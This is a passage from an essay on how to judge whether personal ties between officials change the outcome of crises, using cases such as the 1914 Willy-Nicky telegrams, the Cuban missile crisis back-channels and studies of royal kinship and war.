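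The people who recommend building relationships usually claim that ties make a good ending more likely, not that ties are necessary. Richardson said that knowing Kidd "helped a lot", and Karnofsky hoped that relationships would make crises go more smoothly. The Harvard report on the Boston bombing comes closer to calling ties necessary when it describes relationships as critical, as does gabsherm's suggestion that existing relationships, proposals and trusted people almost entirely determine crisis laws. But neither says that a crisis cannot end well without a tie. One clear exception would refute that claim, and the researcher who stopped WannaCry by buying a domain name seems to have been one, since he didn't need to know anybody to buy it. Dion would agree that successes alone are not enough to show that ties make a good ending more likely.

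He also warns that researchers who use his test must not find the successes by looking for the supposed cause. Someone who collects successes from diplomats' memoirs about their friendships will find a personal tie every time.

### Willy and Nicky in July 1914

Authors do record some crises in which a close tie failed. The German emperor Wilhelm II and the Russian tsar Nicholas II were distant cousins who wrote to each other in English as "Willy" and "Nicky". On 28 July 1914 Germany's ally Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia, which Russia wanted to protect. *The Willy-Nicky Telegrams* reprints ten messages the two men exchanged between 29 July and 1 August. Nicholas begged Wilhelm "in the name of our old friendship" to restrain his allies. Wilhelm wrote of their "hearty and tender friendship" and said he was pressing Austria to reach an understanding with Russia. Germany declared war on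 Russia on 1 August.

The correspondence did have some effect. In *Cousins on the Brink*, Žukas (2026) recounts that Nicholas had signed an order to mobilise the whole Russian army when a telegram from Wilhelm arrived on the evening of 29 July. Within 20 minutes he withdrew the order and mobilised only against Austria. The next day his minister Sergei Sazonov talked him into full mobilisation. Žukas reports the historian Christopher Clark's view that the telegrams could delay decisions but not change either country's strategic position. They may also have done some harm. An earlier historian, Sidney Fay, argued that Nicholas's remarks about Russia's military preparations angered Wilhelm, who believed his own mediation was sincere.

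It is unclear how much of this was due to a personal tie. The German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, wrote at least the first of Wilhelm's telegrams, and according to Clark both foreign ministries vetted the exchange. We can learn less about friendship from this case if much of the wording came from officials. Fritz Fischer dismissed Wilhelm's peace efforts as theatre, and Gordon Martel thinks the chancellor mainly wanted Russia to look like the aggressor if war came. Gerd Krumeich, by contrast, sees the first telegram as a real turn towards moderation. Žukas concludes that the two monarchs kept some power to intervene, within narrow limits.

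Even if the friendship was entirely sincere, 1914 is one case in the cell for crises where the leaders had a tie and the outcome was bad. It disproves the idea that a close tie between leaders guarantees peace, but ties could still help on average. In the example where ties added 20 points, 48 of the 120 crises with ties still ended badly.

We know about this failure partly because one side wanted to publicise it. The German government printed telegrams in *The German White-Book* (1914), its defence of its own conduct, under a title accusing Russia and its ruler of having "betrayed Germany's confidence". A New York newspaper published more of the correspondence in 1917, and a book followed with a foreword by Theodore Roosevelt. If two port officials trust each other too much and a chemical fire gets out of hand, their emails are unlikely to be published.

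### Why some people have ties and others don't

Sekhon did not think his completed table settled the question about revolutions. Weak states may be more likely both to be attacked and to have revolutions, which would make weakness a confounder. Personal ties raise the same problem, because people choose whom to get to know. A review of management research that Duso co-wrote describes the general problem: organisations make decisions based on the results they expect, so simply comparing those that did something with those that didn't can mislead.

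Some choices make personal ties look more helpful than they are. Diplomats enjoy the company of allies, for example, and royal families arranged marriages for political reasons. Other choices make ties look less helpful, as when towns on a flood plain hold joint exercises or a government sends its most sociable envoy to its most dangerous neighbour.

The bias can be large in either direction. Suppose there are 100 easy crises and 100 hard ones. Easy crises end well 80% of the time without a tie and 90% of the time with one. For hard crises, the figures are 30% and 40%, so a tie adds 10 percentage points in both groups. In both rows below, half of the 200 crises involve a tie.

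| Who has ties | Ended well, with a tie | Ended well, without a tie | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 of the easy crises and 20 of the hard ones | 80% | 40% | +40 points |
| 20 of the easy crises and 80 of the hard ones | 50% | 70% | −20 points |

The second row matters for AI strategy because it includes ties between officials of rival states if governments build those ties out of fear of a confrontation. In that case, past examples of such ties may look less useful than they were.

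Researchers can correct for this by comparing crises that were equally hard at the start. They have to rate difficulty using information available before the crisis, such as the height of the river or the state of relations a year earlier. If they rate it afterwards, they will tend to see the crises that ended well as the easy ones.

Personal ties may keep some disputes from becoming crises, as when two officials who trust each other settle a dispute with one phone call. Dion discusses a related problem in research on deterrence, meaning the use of threats to discourage an attack. Richard Lebow had studied confrontations in which at least one side thought war was possible. Christopher Achen and Duncan Snidal objected that researchers cannot learn how often deterrence succeeds by studying only crises, because successful deterrence often prevents a crisis. Suppose 100 pairs of officials with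 ties and 100 pairs without each face one dispute, and half the disputes in each group are easy and half hard. The pairs with ties settle all 50 of their easy disputes by phone. Their hard disputes become crises, and 40% of those end well. Among the pairs without ties, every dispute becomes a crisis, and 90% of the easy ones and 40% of the hard ones end well. A list of crises would show success in 40% of cases with ties and 65% without. Counting all the disputes, including those settled by phone, the success rate is 70% with ties and 65% without.

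### Drawing up a list without looking at the endings

A researcher can avoid selection on the outcome by fixing the list of cases before she knows how they ended. Geddes advises identifying every case the claim should apply to, and sampling at random if there are too many to study. For floods, the set might be every occasion in the past 20 years when a river gauge in Texas passed a certain height. A list of federal disaster declarations would be worse, because officials declare a disaster partly based on how bad things have become, and a governor with friends in Washington might get a declaration more easily. For disputes between governments, the list could start from incidents such as border shootings or arrests of foreign citizens, which happen before anyone has had a chance to calm things down. Air accident files would be unsuitable because they leave out the flights that landed safely.

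The list should be long. If 60% of crises with ties end well and 40% of those without ties do, a study needs about 95 crises in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the rates are 60% and 50%, it needs nearly 400 in each. Few researchers could study so many crises in depth, so they would have to settle for a rough measure of ties, such as whether two officials had attended the same meetings. Geddes accepts that studying cases chosen because they succeeded is ideal for showing how something happens and suggesting causes, and a researcher could still study a few crises from the list closely for that purpose.

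She should also decide in advance when to measure the outcome. Geddes cites the economist Albert Hirschman, who argued that countries eventually learn to control inflation. His study of Chile ended in 1961, when inflation was 10%, down from 84% in 1955. There was no sign in the next decade's figures that Chile had learned to control it. Someone who judged Wilhelm and Nicholas's friendship in 1913 might also have counted it a success, since Fay thought that their earlier letters had strengthened relations between the two countries. For a flood, the researcher might count deaths after 30 days and families still without housing after a year, regardless of what newspapers reported in the first week.

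Different people should record ties and outcomes. One person can use calendars, staff lists and emails written before the crisis to decide whether the two officials knew each other, without learning how the crisis ended. Another can measure the outcome without knowing about the tie. Both should spend about the same time on each case. Historians have searched every letter that Wilhelm and Nicholas exchanged, while the only record of a small flood may be one folder in a county office. A thin folder will often contain no sign of a tie even where there was one. The researcher should record such a case as "unknown", not "no tie". Otherwise ties will seem common in famous crises only because somebody looked for them there.

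## Would this crisis have ended differently without the tie?

Even a complete list of crises could show only how much personal ties matter on average, not whether knowing Nim Kidd changed anything for David Richardson in Texas. Fearon (1991), in *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science*, argued that a researcher who can't run an experiment has two ways to test a claim about one event. She can look for real cases that resemble it but lack the supposed cause, or imagine the same event without that cause. Real crises that match except for one friendship are scarce, so most people who say that a tie decided a crisis rely on an imagined case, usually without describing it. Fearon gave no firm answer on whether arguments from imagined cases are a sound way to test causes, but he asked people who make them to spell them out.

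### Choosing a "what if"

The political scientists Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin drew up rules for counterfactual arguments in 1996, and Levy revised and extended them in *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis* (2015). One rule is to change as little of history as possible, which Levy calls a minimal rewrite. His example is the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand in June 1914, which was more likely to fail than succeed. Imagining 1914 without the assassination requires only a missed shot, while imagining it without nationalism would mean rewriting decades of European history, and nobody could say what else would have been different.

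Removing a long friendship from history, like removing nationalism, would change much else. Two officials who have worked together for 20 years would have had different careers if they had never met, and might not have been in charge when the crisis came. It is easier to imagine someone else on duty, just as it is easier to imagine that a shot missed. Illness or a cancelled flight could have left Richardson's job that week to an equally able deputy who had never met Kidd.

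The change also has to be specific. Franz Ferdinand could have survived in different ways, and Levy points out that Austria might have reacted differently if the assassin had missed him but killed his wife than if nobody had fired at all. "Without the tie" could likewise mean that a stranger made the same phone call, that nobody called, or that the two officials disliked each other. Someone who says that a friendship resolved a crisis may be imagining that nobody would have called, which is the comparison that makes the friendship look most valuable. The comparison with a stranger is usually more useful for judging the advice to build relationships, because most offices have somebody whose job is to call.

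The next thing to examine is the chain of steps between the tie and the outcome. In the earlier example, the governor has to call the general sooner than a stranger would have, the general has to believe her more readily, the troops have to leave earlier as a result, and the earlier departure has to save people. If each step is 80% likely given the ones before it, the whole chain is only 41% likely. This is why Levy trusts short chains more than long ones.

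The rest of the story must also still be possible after the change. The philosopher Nelson Goodman called this *cotenability*. Fearon illustrates it with the theory that widespread faith in attacking first, the "cult of the offensive", caused the First World War. Scott Sagan objected that leaders who believed in defence would have faced a different strategic problem, which could also have led to war. Similarly, if the governor had not known the general, she might have asked the army for a liaison officer months earlier, because people who lack a friend in an important place often make other arrangements. A critic has to show that removing the friendship would have changed something else that affected the outcome. Fearon adds that it is not enough to say the two were bound to become friends.

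Events can also return to their original course when one cause is removed. In 1965 a Vietcong attack on an American base at Pleiku came shortly before the United States escalated the Vietnam War, and some historians treat it as an important cause. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, remarked that Pleikus were "like streetcars", because another would soon come along. Similarly, if a duty officer would have phoned at 3 a.m. with the warning that a friend gave at 2, the friendship affected the outcome only if the extra hour mattered.

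Even if a crisis would have ended differently without a personal tie, that may not support the advice to build relationships. Pascal suggested that if Cleopatra's nose had been shorter, the history of the West might have been different, and Fearon asks whether her nose was therefore a cause of the First World War. One of his answers is that a cause must make the outcome noticeably more likely, which her nose did not do. Similarly, if dinner with an old friend keeps an official out of a building on the night it collapses, and she goes on to lead the rescue, the rescue might have gone worse without the friendship, but dinners with friends don't generally improve rescues.

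### Evidence that separates the possibilities

A well-chosen "what if" says what to look for in the records. Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, describes *process tracing* as the systematic examination of evidence from inside a case to test explanations of it. He sorts evidence into four tests:

- A *hoop test* is one that the claim must pass. A friend's warning can't have changed a decision if it arrived afterwards. Passing does little to confirm the claim, since many useless warnings also arrive in time.
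- A *smoking-gun test* looks for something that would be hard to explain unless the claim were true. Finding it strongly supports the claim, but not finding it is only mildly damaging.
- A *doubly decisive test* confirms one explanation and eliminates the others.
- A *straw-in-the-wind test* shifts the balance slightly and settles nothing.

The tests draw informally on Bayesian reasoning, as an article by Andrew Bennett in *Qualitative & Multi-Method Research* (2014) notes, and the same likelihood ratio that measures the value of testimony makes the connection exact. To use it, we turn our initial probability into odds and multiply:

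odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio.

Suppose there is a 30% chance that a tie changed the outcome, which gives odds of 0.30/0.70, or 0.43. Suppose also that a memoirist would credit the tie with probability 0.9 if it mattered and 0.6 if it did not. If the memoirist does credit it, we multiply the odds by the likelihood ratio, 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, to get 0.64. This raises the probability that the tie changed the outcome from 30% to about 39%.

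Now suppose we find a dated record showing that an official changed her decision right after a private exchange with her friend, for a reason that only the friend had given her. Such records are rare even when a tie matters, so we might put the probability of finding one at 0.3 if the tie mattered and 0.02 if it did not. The ratio of 15 raises the probability that the tie mattered from 30% to 87%. The next table applies the same calculation to one example of each test. All the probabilities are invented.

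| Evidence | Probability if the tie mattered | Probability if it did not | Chance the tie mattered, if we find it | Chance if we look and don't find it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A memoir credits the tie (straw in the wind) | 0.90 | 0.60 | 39% | 10% |
| The friend's message arrived before the decision (hoop) | 0.99 | 0.50 | 46% | 1% |
| A dated record shows the decision changing after a private exchange (smoking gun) | 0.30 | 0.02 | 87% | 23% |
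| A full recording of the decision, in which the official gives her friend's word as the reason (doubly decisive) | 0.95 | 0.02 | 95% | 2% |

The names of the tests are only rough guides. With these numbers, we would learn more from a memoir that left the tie out than from one that praised it, since nine authors in ten would have mentioned a tie that mattered. That would change if the author had promised to keep the relationship secret. Collier warned against taking the categories rigidly, and in his 2019 addendum to the article he recommends newer methods that treat the strength of evidence as a matter of degree.

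Several witnesses may also add less evidence than they appear to, because friends who went through a crisis together often read each other's drafts. If two memoirs each have a ratio of 1.5 and are independent, the first raises the chance from 30% to 39% and the second raises it to 49%. If the second author repeated the first, the chance would stay at 39%.

Disproving one explanation doesn't always prove another. Collier's addendum cites work by Sherry Zaks showing that rival explanations can both be true. A general may have trusted the governor and also had a standing order to help her, so finding the order doesn't show that the trust was irrelevant.

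### Lunch with the KGB, October 1962

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was putting nuclear missiles in Cuba. On 26 October, when an American attack on the island seemed increasingly likely, John Scali of ABC News had lunch in Washington with a Soviet embassy official who called himself Fomin but was really Aleksandr Feklisov, head of the KGB's Washington station. The two had been meeting for over a year, so they had a personal tie.

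According to Scali, Feklisov proposed that the Soviets dismantle the missile bases under United Nations supervision, Fidel Castro promise never to accept offensive weapons again, and the United States pledge not to invade. Scali took this to the State Department, where Secretary of State Dean Rusk considered it the first concrete offer from Moscow. That evening Scali told Feklisov that the highest authority saw "real possibilities" in it. Two days later the crisis ended on public terms much like those they had discussed. After a former official revealed the contacts in 1964, most people assumed that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had used Feklisov to test an offer when other communication had broken down.

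If the lunch shaped Khrushchev's proposals, news of it must have reached him before he made them. *Using KGB Documents* (Fursenko and Naftali 1995) applies this hoop test with files from the Russian foreign intelligence archive. Feklisov cabled Moscow at about midnight, after both meetings. His report arrived at 2:20 p.m. Moscow time on 27 October, nearly a day after Khrushchev had sent President Kennedy a private letter suggesting a settlement based on an American promise not to invade. Deciphering and summarising the cable took about an hour, and it then stayed in the office of the KGB's chairman for four more. By the time the Foreign Ministry received it, Khrushchev had sent a second letter, which demanded that the United States also remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey. Scali and Feklisov met again on 27 October, but Feklisov's report of that meeting reached the ministry at 7 p.m.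 on 28 October, an hour after Khrushchev had publicly accepted Kennedy's terms.

So the contacts could not have produced either letter. Fursenko and Naftali went further and called them a sideshow that played no part in how the two governments ended the crisis. The timing alone does not prove that, because the first cable reached the Foreign Ministry on the evening of 27 October, almost a day before Khrushchev's acceptance, and someone could have shown it to him before he decided. But by then Kennedy was sending Khrushchev much the same terms directly, along with a private assurance about Turkey that Scali had never mentioned. Even if Khrushchev read Feklisov's cable, it would have told him little that he wasn't about to hear from Kennedy.

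The records are less clear about who proposed the settlement. Scali wrote in his notes that Feklisov was frightened of war and offered the terms. Feklisov reported in his cable that Scali was frightened and wondered aloud why Castro couldn't offer to remove the missiles in return for a guarantee. Both men wrote within hours, so their memories had little time to fade, but each may have had reasons to attribute the idea to the other. A KGB officer, for example, would have broken the rules by making up an offer. The arrival times are more trustworthy than the accounts of the conversation, because the staff who logged the cable had no stake in how the lunch was portrayed.

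Feklisov's memoirs, published in 1994, match the files less closely than his cable matches Scali's notes. In the memoirs he denied that he and Scali had tried to find a way out of the crisis at their first meeting that day, but his own cable shows them discussing one. He also explained in the cable who Scali was, which he would hardly have needed to do if his superiors in Moscow had already considered the journalist a channel to the White House.

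The tie may still have mattered in Washington. Khrushchev's first letter was vague, and Kennedy's advisers read it together with what Scali had brought them. Kennedy was convinced that Feklisov spoke for Khrushchev, although Khrushchev knew nothing about the lunch. If this mistake made Kennedy more willing to answer the first letter and set aside the second, the friendship helped through a misunderstanding. However, a similar proposal might have reached Kennedy without the lunch. The UN secretary-general, U Thant, had been suggesting one since 24 October, and Feklisov told Scali that the Cubans had raised it in the Security Council. To close the deal, Kennedy sent his brother Robert, not Scali, to see the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin.

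People still tell the old story. One of Feklisov's children wrote for the Russian International Affairs Council that without the KGB station's involvement, the world might have ended in a nuclear disaster. In this account, Scali presented the American terms, and the meetings took place at 11 a.m. and about 4:30 p.m. In the version that Fursenko and Naftali summarise, they took place at 1:30 and after 7:30.

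### What Robert Kennedy's memoir left out

Robert Kennedy described his evening with Dobrynin in *Thirteen Days*, a memoir published in 1969, after his death. The book portrays him as a voice of restraint among the president's advisers, and American Diplomacy's *Robert Kennedy and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2007) traces the heroic view of him in later histories to it. President Kennedy had secretly recorded many of his meetings with the advisers. According to a History News Network article, until the recordings became public in the late 1990s, historians assumed that Robert had been the leading dove, mainly because of his memoir.

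In *The Cuban Missile Crisis in American Memory*, the historian Sheldon Stern compared Robert Kennedy's memoir with the tapes and found that Kennedy was a consistent hardliner who opposed a naval blockade and preferred air strikes. A handwritten note by Kennedy is consistent with the tapes. Another article in the History News Network reports that he wrote to the president, "if we go in we go in hard", at a 9 p.m. meeting on 27 October, after seeing Dobrynin. The tapes still need interpreting, since someone can argue for air strikes in a meeting and still deliver a peace offer elsewhere. A defender of Kennedy whom Stern criticises thinks Kennedy saw it as his job to press for every alternative. But someone who read only the memoir would not know that his position needed interpreting.

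The memoir also credits Robert with the idea of answering Khrushchev's first letter and ignoring the second. Ted Sorensen, the president's speechwriter, had written in 1965 that the president decided this. Yet when Sorensen completed the manuscript of *Thirteen Days*, he left Robert's claim in, according to another History News Network article. Others credit Llewellyn Thompson, a former ambassador to Moscow. Sorensen and Robert are therefore not two separate witnesses for the version in *Thirteen Days*.

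Sorensen made a more important change to the account of Kennedy's meeting with Dobrynin. In the published version, Kennedy refuses any exchange involving the missiles in Turkey and only mentions that they will probably be gone soon anyway. At a conference in Moscow in 1989, after prodding from Dobrynin, Sorensen admitted that Kennedy's diary had been "very explicit" that the missiles were part of the deal. He had cut the passage because the deal was still secret when he edited the book. According to Dobrynin's cable to Moscow of 27 October 1962, which the National Security Archive reproduces beside the other accounts, Kennedy said that the president was ready to reach an agreement on Turkey, that withdrawing the missiles would take four or five months, and that he could say nothing about it in public.

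Sorensen's cut matters for any claim about personal relationships because it removed a rival explanation. Without the passage, the meeting reads as two men talking frankly under pressure until Kennedy convinces the other that his brother means what he says. But the passage shows that Kennedy also offered something Khrushchev had asked for that same day, so we can't assume that frankness ended the crisis.

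Khrushchev also altered the account of the meeting in his memoirs, where he recalled Dobrynin reporting that the American army might overthrow the president and seize power. Rusk, who had not been in the room, said that Khrushchev had either misunderstood or misused Kennedy's words. In the cable, Kennedy mentions as if in passing that there are unreasonable people among the generals, "and not only among the generals", who are eager for a fight. Some of the drama in Khrushchev's version may therefore have come from his memory or his politics.

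### What the archives miss

The same episode shows how much official documents can leave out. President Kennedy's formal letter of 27 October accepted the implied terms of Khrushchev's first letter and didn't mention Turkey. Kennedy sent the assurance about Turkey only by word of mouth that day. Bundy later wrote that the nine people who agreed on it in the president's office resolved to tell nobody else, and that as far as he knew none of them did. Bundy and Rusk insisted for years that there had been no deal.

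The historian Niall Ferguson proposed considering only alternatives that people wrote down at the time. Levy rejects this as too strict, since people don't write everything down and some records get lost. Telephone calls and private reassurances often leave no record. Trust is especially likely to go unrecorded, because an official who trusts her counterpart has less reason to ask for anything in writing.

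The likelihood ratio shows how weak the evidence from a missing record can be. In the smoking-gun example, finding no record lowered the chance that the tie mattered from 30% to 23%. If private influence left a clear trace only 5% of the time, and a misleading trace turned up 0.5% of the time where there was no influence, finding nothing would lower it only to 29%. Fursenko and Naftali had stronger evidence because the KGB logged when cables arrived. They found the message itself, and the logged time showed that it did not reach Khrushchev in time for his letters.

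Missing records also can't show that a personal tie decided a crisis. A biographer who explains why a crucial phone call would have left no record has answered the objection that none exists, but he has given readers no new reason to believe the call took place.

### If Benjamin Strong had lived

Economic historians have argued for 60 years about whether the Great Depression would have been less severe if Benjamin Strong had lived. Strong led the Federal Reserve Bank of New York from 1914 until his death in October 1928, and was the most influential figure in the Federal Reserve System, which consists of a board in Washington and 12 regional banks. He was also a close friend of Montagu Norman, the governor of the Bank of England. In *A Monetary History of the United States* (1963), Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz blamed the severity of the Depression largely on the Federal Reserve, which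 let the quantity of money fall by more than a third between 1929 and 1933. They thought Strong would very likely have acted differently. In their view, he would have understood the banking crisis of late 1930, known from experience to put cash into the banks by buying government bonds, and had the standing to persuade the other regional banks to go along.

Their best evidence that standing mattered is the experience of Strong's successor, George Harrison, who had been his deputy and took over both the office and the contact with Norman. In the summer of 1930 Harrison urged the other regional banks to buy more bonds, and most of them refused. If he wanted roughly what Strong would have wanted, he may have failed because he lacked the influence Strong had built up over 14 years. But Strong did not always get his way either. In 1927 the Chicago bank refused to cut its interest rate until the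 board in Washington ordered it to. And by 1930 the committee that decided on bond purchases had grown from five banks to all 12, so Strong would have had more people to persuade.

Other economists doubt that Strong would have tried, or that it would have worked so well. Elmus Wicker argued in 1965 that Strong bought bonds in 1924 and 1927 for international reasons, above all to help Britain return to the gold standard and stay on it. Friedman and Schwartz had read these purchases as early efforts to steady the American economy. If Wicker is right, the purchases are weak evidence of what Strong would have done when American banks were failing. Allan Meltzer, at first with Karl Brunner, and later David Wheelock argued that officials followed much the same guides before and after Strong's death, particularly how much commercial banks were borrowing from the Federal Reserve. Borrowing was low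 in 1930, and officials took this to mean that money was already plentiful. Strong had relied on the same guide and might have made the same mistake.

In *Did Monetary Forces Cause the Great Depression?* (1976), Peter Temin argued that spending collapsed first and that the fall in money followed from it. He pointed out that short-term interest rates fell after the 1929 crash, which would be unexpected if a shortage of money had been driving the decline. If he was right, a Federal Reserve under Strong could have done less about the early slump than Friedman and Schwartz believed.

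For Strong to lead the bank vigorously in late 1930, he would have to be a much healthier man. He had suffered from tuberculosis since 1916 and had often been away from work for months. His survival is therefore a larger change to history than it first appears, even though Levy counts deaths in office among the easiest events to imagine otherwise. Strong also died two years before the banking crisis. If he had been healthy, he would have had a say in how the Federal Reserve responded to the stock market boom of 1929, so he might have faced a different or milder crisis in 1930. Friedman and Schwartz's argument requires him to change policy in late 1930 but leave the previous two years much as they were.

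Their claim is also only partly about ties. Imagining that Strong had lived preserves his judgment, experience and authority as well as his friendships. Levy notes the same difficulty with imagining Al Gore as president in 2003, because Gore would have brought different advisers. To isolate Strong's ties, we would have to imagine him alive with the same opinions but without close relationships among the other central bankers, or imagine Harrison with Strong's friendships but Harrison's own judgment. Either change would be substantial. Harrison is the closest real comparison, but he also differed from Strong in experience and temperament.

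The friendship with Norman is unlikely to have been what was missing, because Harrison needed votes from Americans. Some critics even thought the friendship had done damage. Herbert Hoover, who was president when the Depression began, blamed Strong's efforts to help Europe in 1927 for feeding the stock market boom. But Hoover had his own record to defend, so his memoirs need as much checking as Robert Kennedy's. Better evidence would come from the regional banks, such as a 1930 letter in which a governor rejected Harrison's plan but said he would have gone along with it for Strong.

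## Comparing states with and without ties between their leaders and diplomats

To learn whether ties between officials usually help, researchers have to compare many pairs of people with and without ties, preferably where chance decides which pairs have them. One case isn't enough, even if a letter from 1930 showed that a regional governor would have voted with Benjamin Strong. Two studies of conflict between states come close to such a comparison. One uses the deaths of royal relatives in Europe, and the other uses the schedule on which the United States replaces its ambassadors. Both found more conflict after a connection ended, although it is debatable whether either connection was a personal tie.

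### Deaths in the royal family

Benzell and Cooke's *A Network of Thrones* (2021) combines a family tree of European royalty with lists of rulers and wars from 1495 to 1918. They treated two rulers as connected if a chain of living people joined them, each the parent, child, sibling or spouse of the next. They measured closeness as 1 divided by the number of links in the shortest chain. Two kings whose children are married to each other are three links apart if they have no shorter connection, so their closeness is 1/3. Rulers with no such chain have a closeness of 0. A 2018 draft of the paper covers 865 pairs of countries. In an average year, 4% of the pairs were at war with each other.

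A simple comparison in the online appendix to Benzell and Cooke's published article, *A Network of Thrones*, found that a marriage between two rulers' children was associated with a yearly risk of war only about 0.9 percentage points lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But dynasties arranged many marriages to end one war or prevent the next, so the rulers with the most reason to fight may also have had the most ties. France and Spain were at war in 29% of the years they coexisted, yet their rulers were on average much more closely connected than those of Russia and Austria, which fought each other in only 2% of years.

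Parents arranged the marriages but rarely controlled when a relative died. The Dutch scholar Erasmus warned in 1516 that a marriage could secure peace only until one of the couple died. According to *Family ties* (2021), an article from the American Economic Association, this remark gave Benzell the idea of studying what happened after deaths instead of after weddings.

### How the deaths stand in for an experiment

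Benzell and Cooke used the deaths as an *instrumental variable*, which is something that changes whether people have a tie but affects the outcome in no other way. Their method has five steps:

1. For each pair of rulers in each year, find the shortest chain of living relatives between them.
2. Note whether anyone on that chain died in the previous five years. Ignore deaths with a political cause, which were seven assassinations, four executions and a duke hit by a cannonball.
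3. Estimate how much such a death reduced the two rulers' closeness. The average drop was 0.06, roughly the difference between four links and five.
4. Estimate how much such a death raised the chance that the two countries were at war in a given year. The increase was 1.65 percentage points.
5. Divide the change in war by the change in closeness.

Steps 3 and 4 compare each pair of countries with its own average and adjust for how warlike the year was across Europe. The last step gives

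effect of closeness on war = 0.0165 / (−0.06) = −0.275.

When a marriage between two rulers' children is the rulers' only connection, losing it lowers their closeness by 1/3. In the 2018 draft, this raises the yearly risk of war by 0.275/3, or about 9.2 percentage points. The AEA gives nearly the same figure, 9.5 points, for the published version.

Either figure is much larger than the average risk of 4%, but a typical death had a much smaller effect. The marriage example involves a loss of closeness more than five times the average one, and the calculation assumes that the risk of war rises in proportion. Benzell and Cooke most directly observed the increase of 1.65 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.9 to 2.4. The chance of a war starting rose by 0.29 points on a base of 0.9%, and the chance of an existing war lasting another year rose by 4.1 points on a base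 of 81.4%.

The evidence is also thinner than the number of observations suggests. The draft has over 88,000 observations, each covering one pair in one year, but only 274 people died on a shortest chain, and each linked about 16 pairs of rulers on average. Just 66 of those deaths were followed by a year of war within five years. To check whether so few deaths could have produced the result by luck, Benzell and Cooke repeated the analysis 10,000 times with random sets of invented deaths. None produced an effect as large as the real one in the same direction.

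### Did the deaths cause wars in some other way?

The random sets rule out luck, but the method also depends on the assumption that the real deaths affected war only by breaking a family connection, which no statistical test can prove.

Benzell and Cooke tried to support this claim with an *event study*, which lines up all the deaths at year zero and plots how often the countries were at war before and after. War became more common after a death in the chain of relatives linking two rulers, and stayed more common for about eight years, roughly the time families took to rebuild the connection. They repeated the analysis for the death of any parent, child, sibling or spouse of either ruler, whether or not that person linked the two. War did not become more common after those deaths, so a ruler's grief or distraction probably doesn't explain the increase.

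The plot also shows that war was already somewhat more common just before the deaths on the chain, as it would be if wars were causing deaths or if some third factor caused both. Benzell and Cooke suggest that a dying relative may have stopped carrying messages a year or two earlier, or that historians date a war from early skirmishes that everyone would have forgotten if the peace had held. Sources do disagree about starting dates, with one placing the start of the War of the Austrian Succession in 1739 and another in 1740. Both suggestions are reasonable but untested. The evidence from close relatives is more reassuring. Wartime hardship should have killed them too, but war was not unusually common before they died.

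A bigger problem is that some of the deaths in Benzell and Cooke's analysis set off wars over who would inherit a vacant throne. Their appendix lists Charles II of Spain, who died childless in 1700, and the Habsburg ruler Charles VI, who died in 1740 after eating poisonous mushrooms. Both deaths count in the analysis because neither had a political cause, but the wars that followed would probably have happened even if nobody had relied on either man as a go-between.

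We can check how much this matters because Benzell and Cooke's 2018 draft repeats the analysis with different sets of deaths. The table converts each result into the effect of losing a marriage between two rulers' children when that marriage is the rulers' only connection.

| Deaths or years included | Increase in yearly risk of war (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All deaths without a political cause | 9.2 | 5 to 13 |
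| Only deaths with a known cause | 10.3 | 5 to 16 |
| No deaths that stress may have hastened | 8.8 | 4 to 13 |
| No deaths of reigning monarchs | 5.0 | 1 to 9 |
| Only people with no known link to either country | 15.0 | 8 to 22 |
| All deaths, before 1800 | 8.9 | 3 to 15 |
| All deaths, after 1800 | 5.8 | 2 to 10 |

Leaving out monarchs nearly halves the estimate. The intervals overlap, so the difference could be chance, but we would expect a drop if some of the wars were about vacant thrones. Counting only outsiders raises the estimate, which is evidence against the idea that the deaths had their effect mainly by unsettling one of the two countries. But this restriction doesn't rule out cases like Charles II of Spain, whose throne England and France fought over although he ruled neither country.

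Small errors of this kind matter because the method divides by 0.06, which multiplies any error by about 17. If disputed inheritances accounted for half a point of the 1.65-point increase, the estimate for a marriage would fall from 9.2 points to 6.4. The 5-point estimate without monarchs is probably the safest, although it still includes the deaths of heirs, which can also unsettle a succession. An effect of that size would more than double the average risk of war.

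### What kind of tie is a royal marriage?

Erasmus also thought that royal marriages caused wars in the long run, because they gave relatives rival claims to the same lands. Benzell and Cooke compared rulers by their nearest common ancestor, living or dead. In the 2018 draft, rulers who shared a grandparent had a yearly risk of war 2.3 points higher than unrelated rulers. The figure in the published appendix is 1.7 points, with a standard error of 1.9, and Benzell and Cooke say the results show no clear significant relationship. They had no instrument for ancestry either. These results only hint that shared ancestry might raise the risk of war, but the reasoning applies to other ties, since two people may be close because they both want something that only one of them can have.

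The living connections were often not personal ties in the sense used here. The shortest chain between two connected rulers averaged seven links, and two people that far apart may never have met or written to each other. The measure can also miss rulers who knew each other very well. Louis XIV of France put his grandson Philip on the Spanish throne. Benzell and Cooke code the two kings as having no living connection after 1711, when Louis's son, who was Philip's father, died, although the kings were both alive and still knew each other.

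Family ties could also keep the peace between rulers who were not friends. The AEA notes that a princess at a foreign court could be a hostage, a representative or a spy. Catherine, a daughter of the Habsburg ruler Ferdinand, married the king of Poland and regularly reported to her father on Poland's dealings with Muscovy. Her letters would have been useful even if the two kings disliked each other. Benzell told the association that people are wrong to roll their eyes at news that a president and a prime minister get along. He may be right, but his data do not record which kings got along.

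### When an American ambassador leaves

Ambassadors more closely resemble the officials that advocates of relationship-building have in mind, because they deal with their counterparts in person for years. Comparing countries with and without an ambassador would be misleading, because governments sometimes withdraw an ambassador when they expect trouble and sometimes keep one in place for the same reason.

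Malis (2021), in *Conflict, Cooperation, and Delegated Diplomacy*, avoided this problem by using an ambassador's arrival three years earlier as the instrument for a turnover. American ambassadors usually serve for about three years, so if one arrives in 2001, the post will probably change hands in 2004. Whoever chose the arrival date is unlikely to have been thinking about a dispute in 2004. Malis defined a turnover year as any year in which the post was vacant for a time, and studied countries that had normal relations with the United States between 1960 and 2014.

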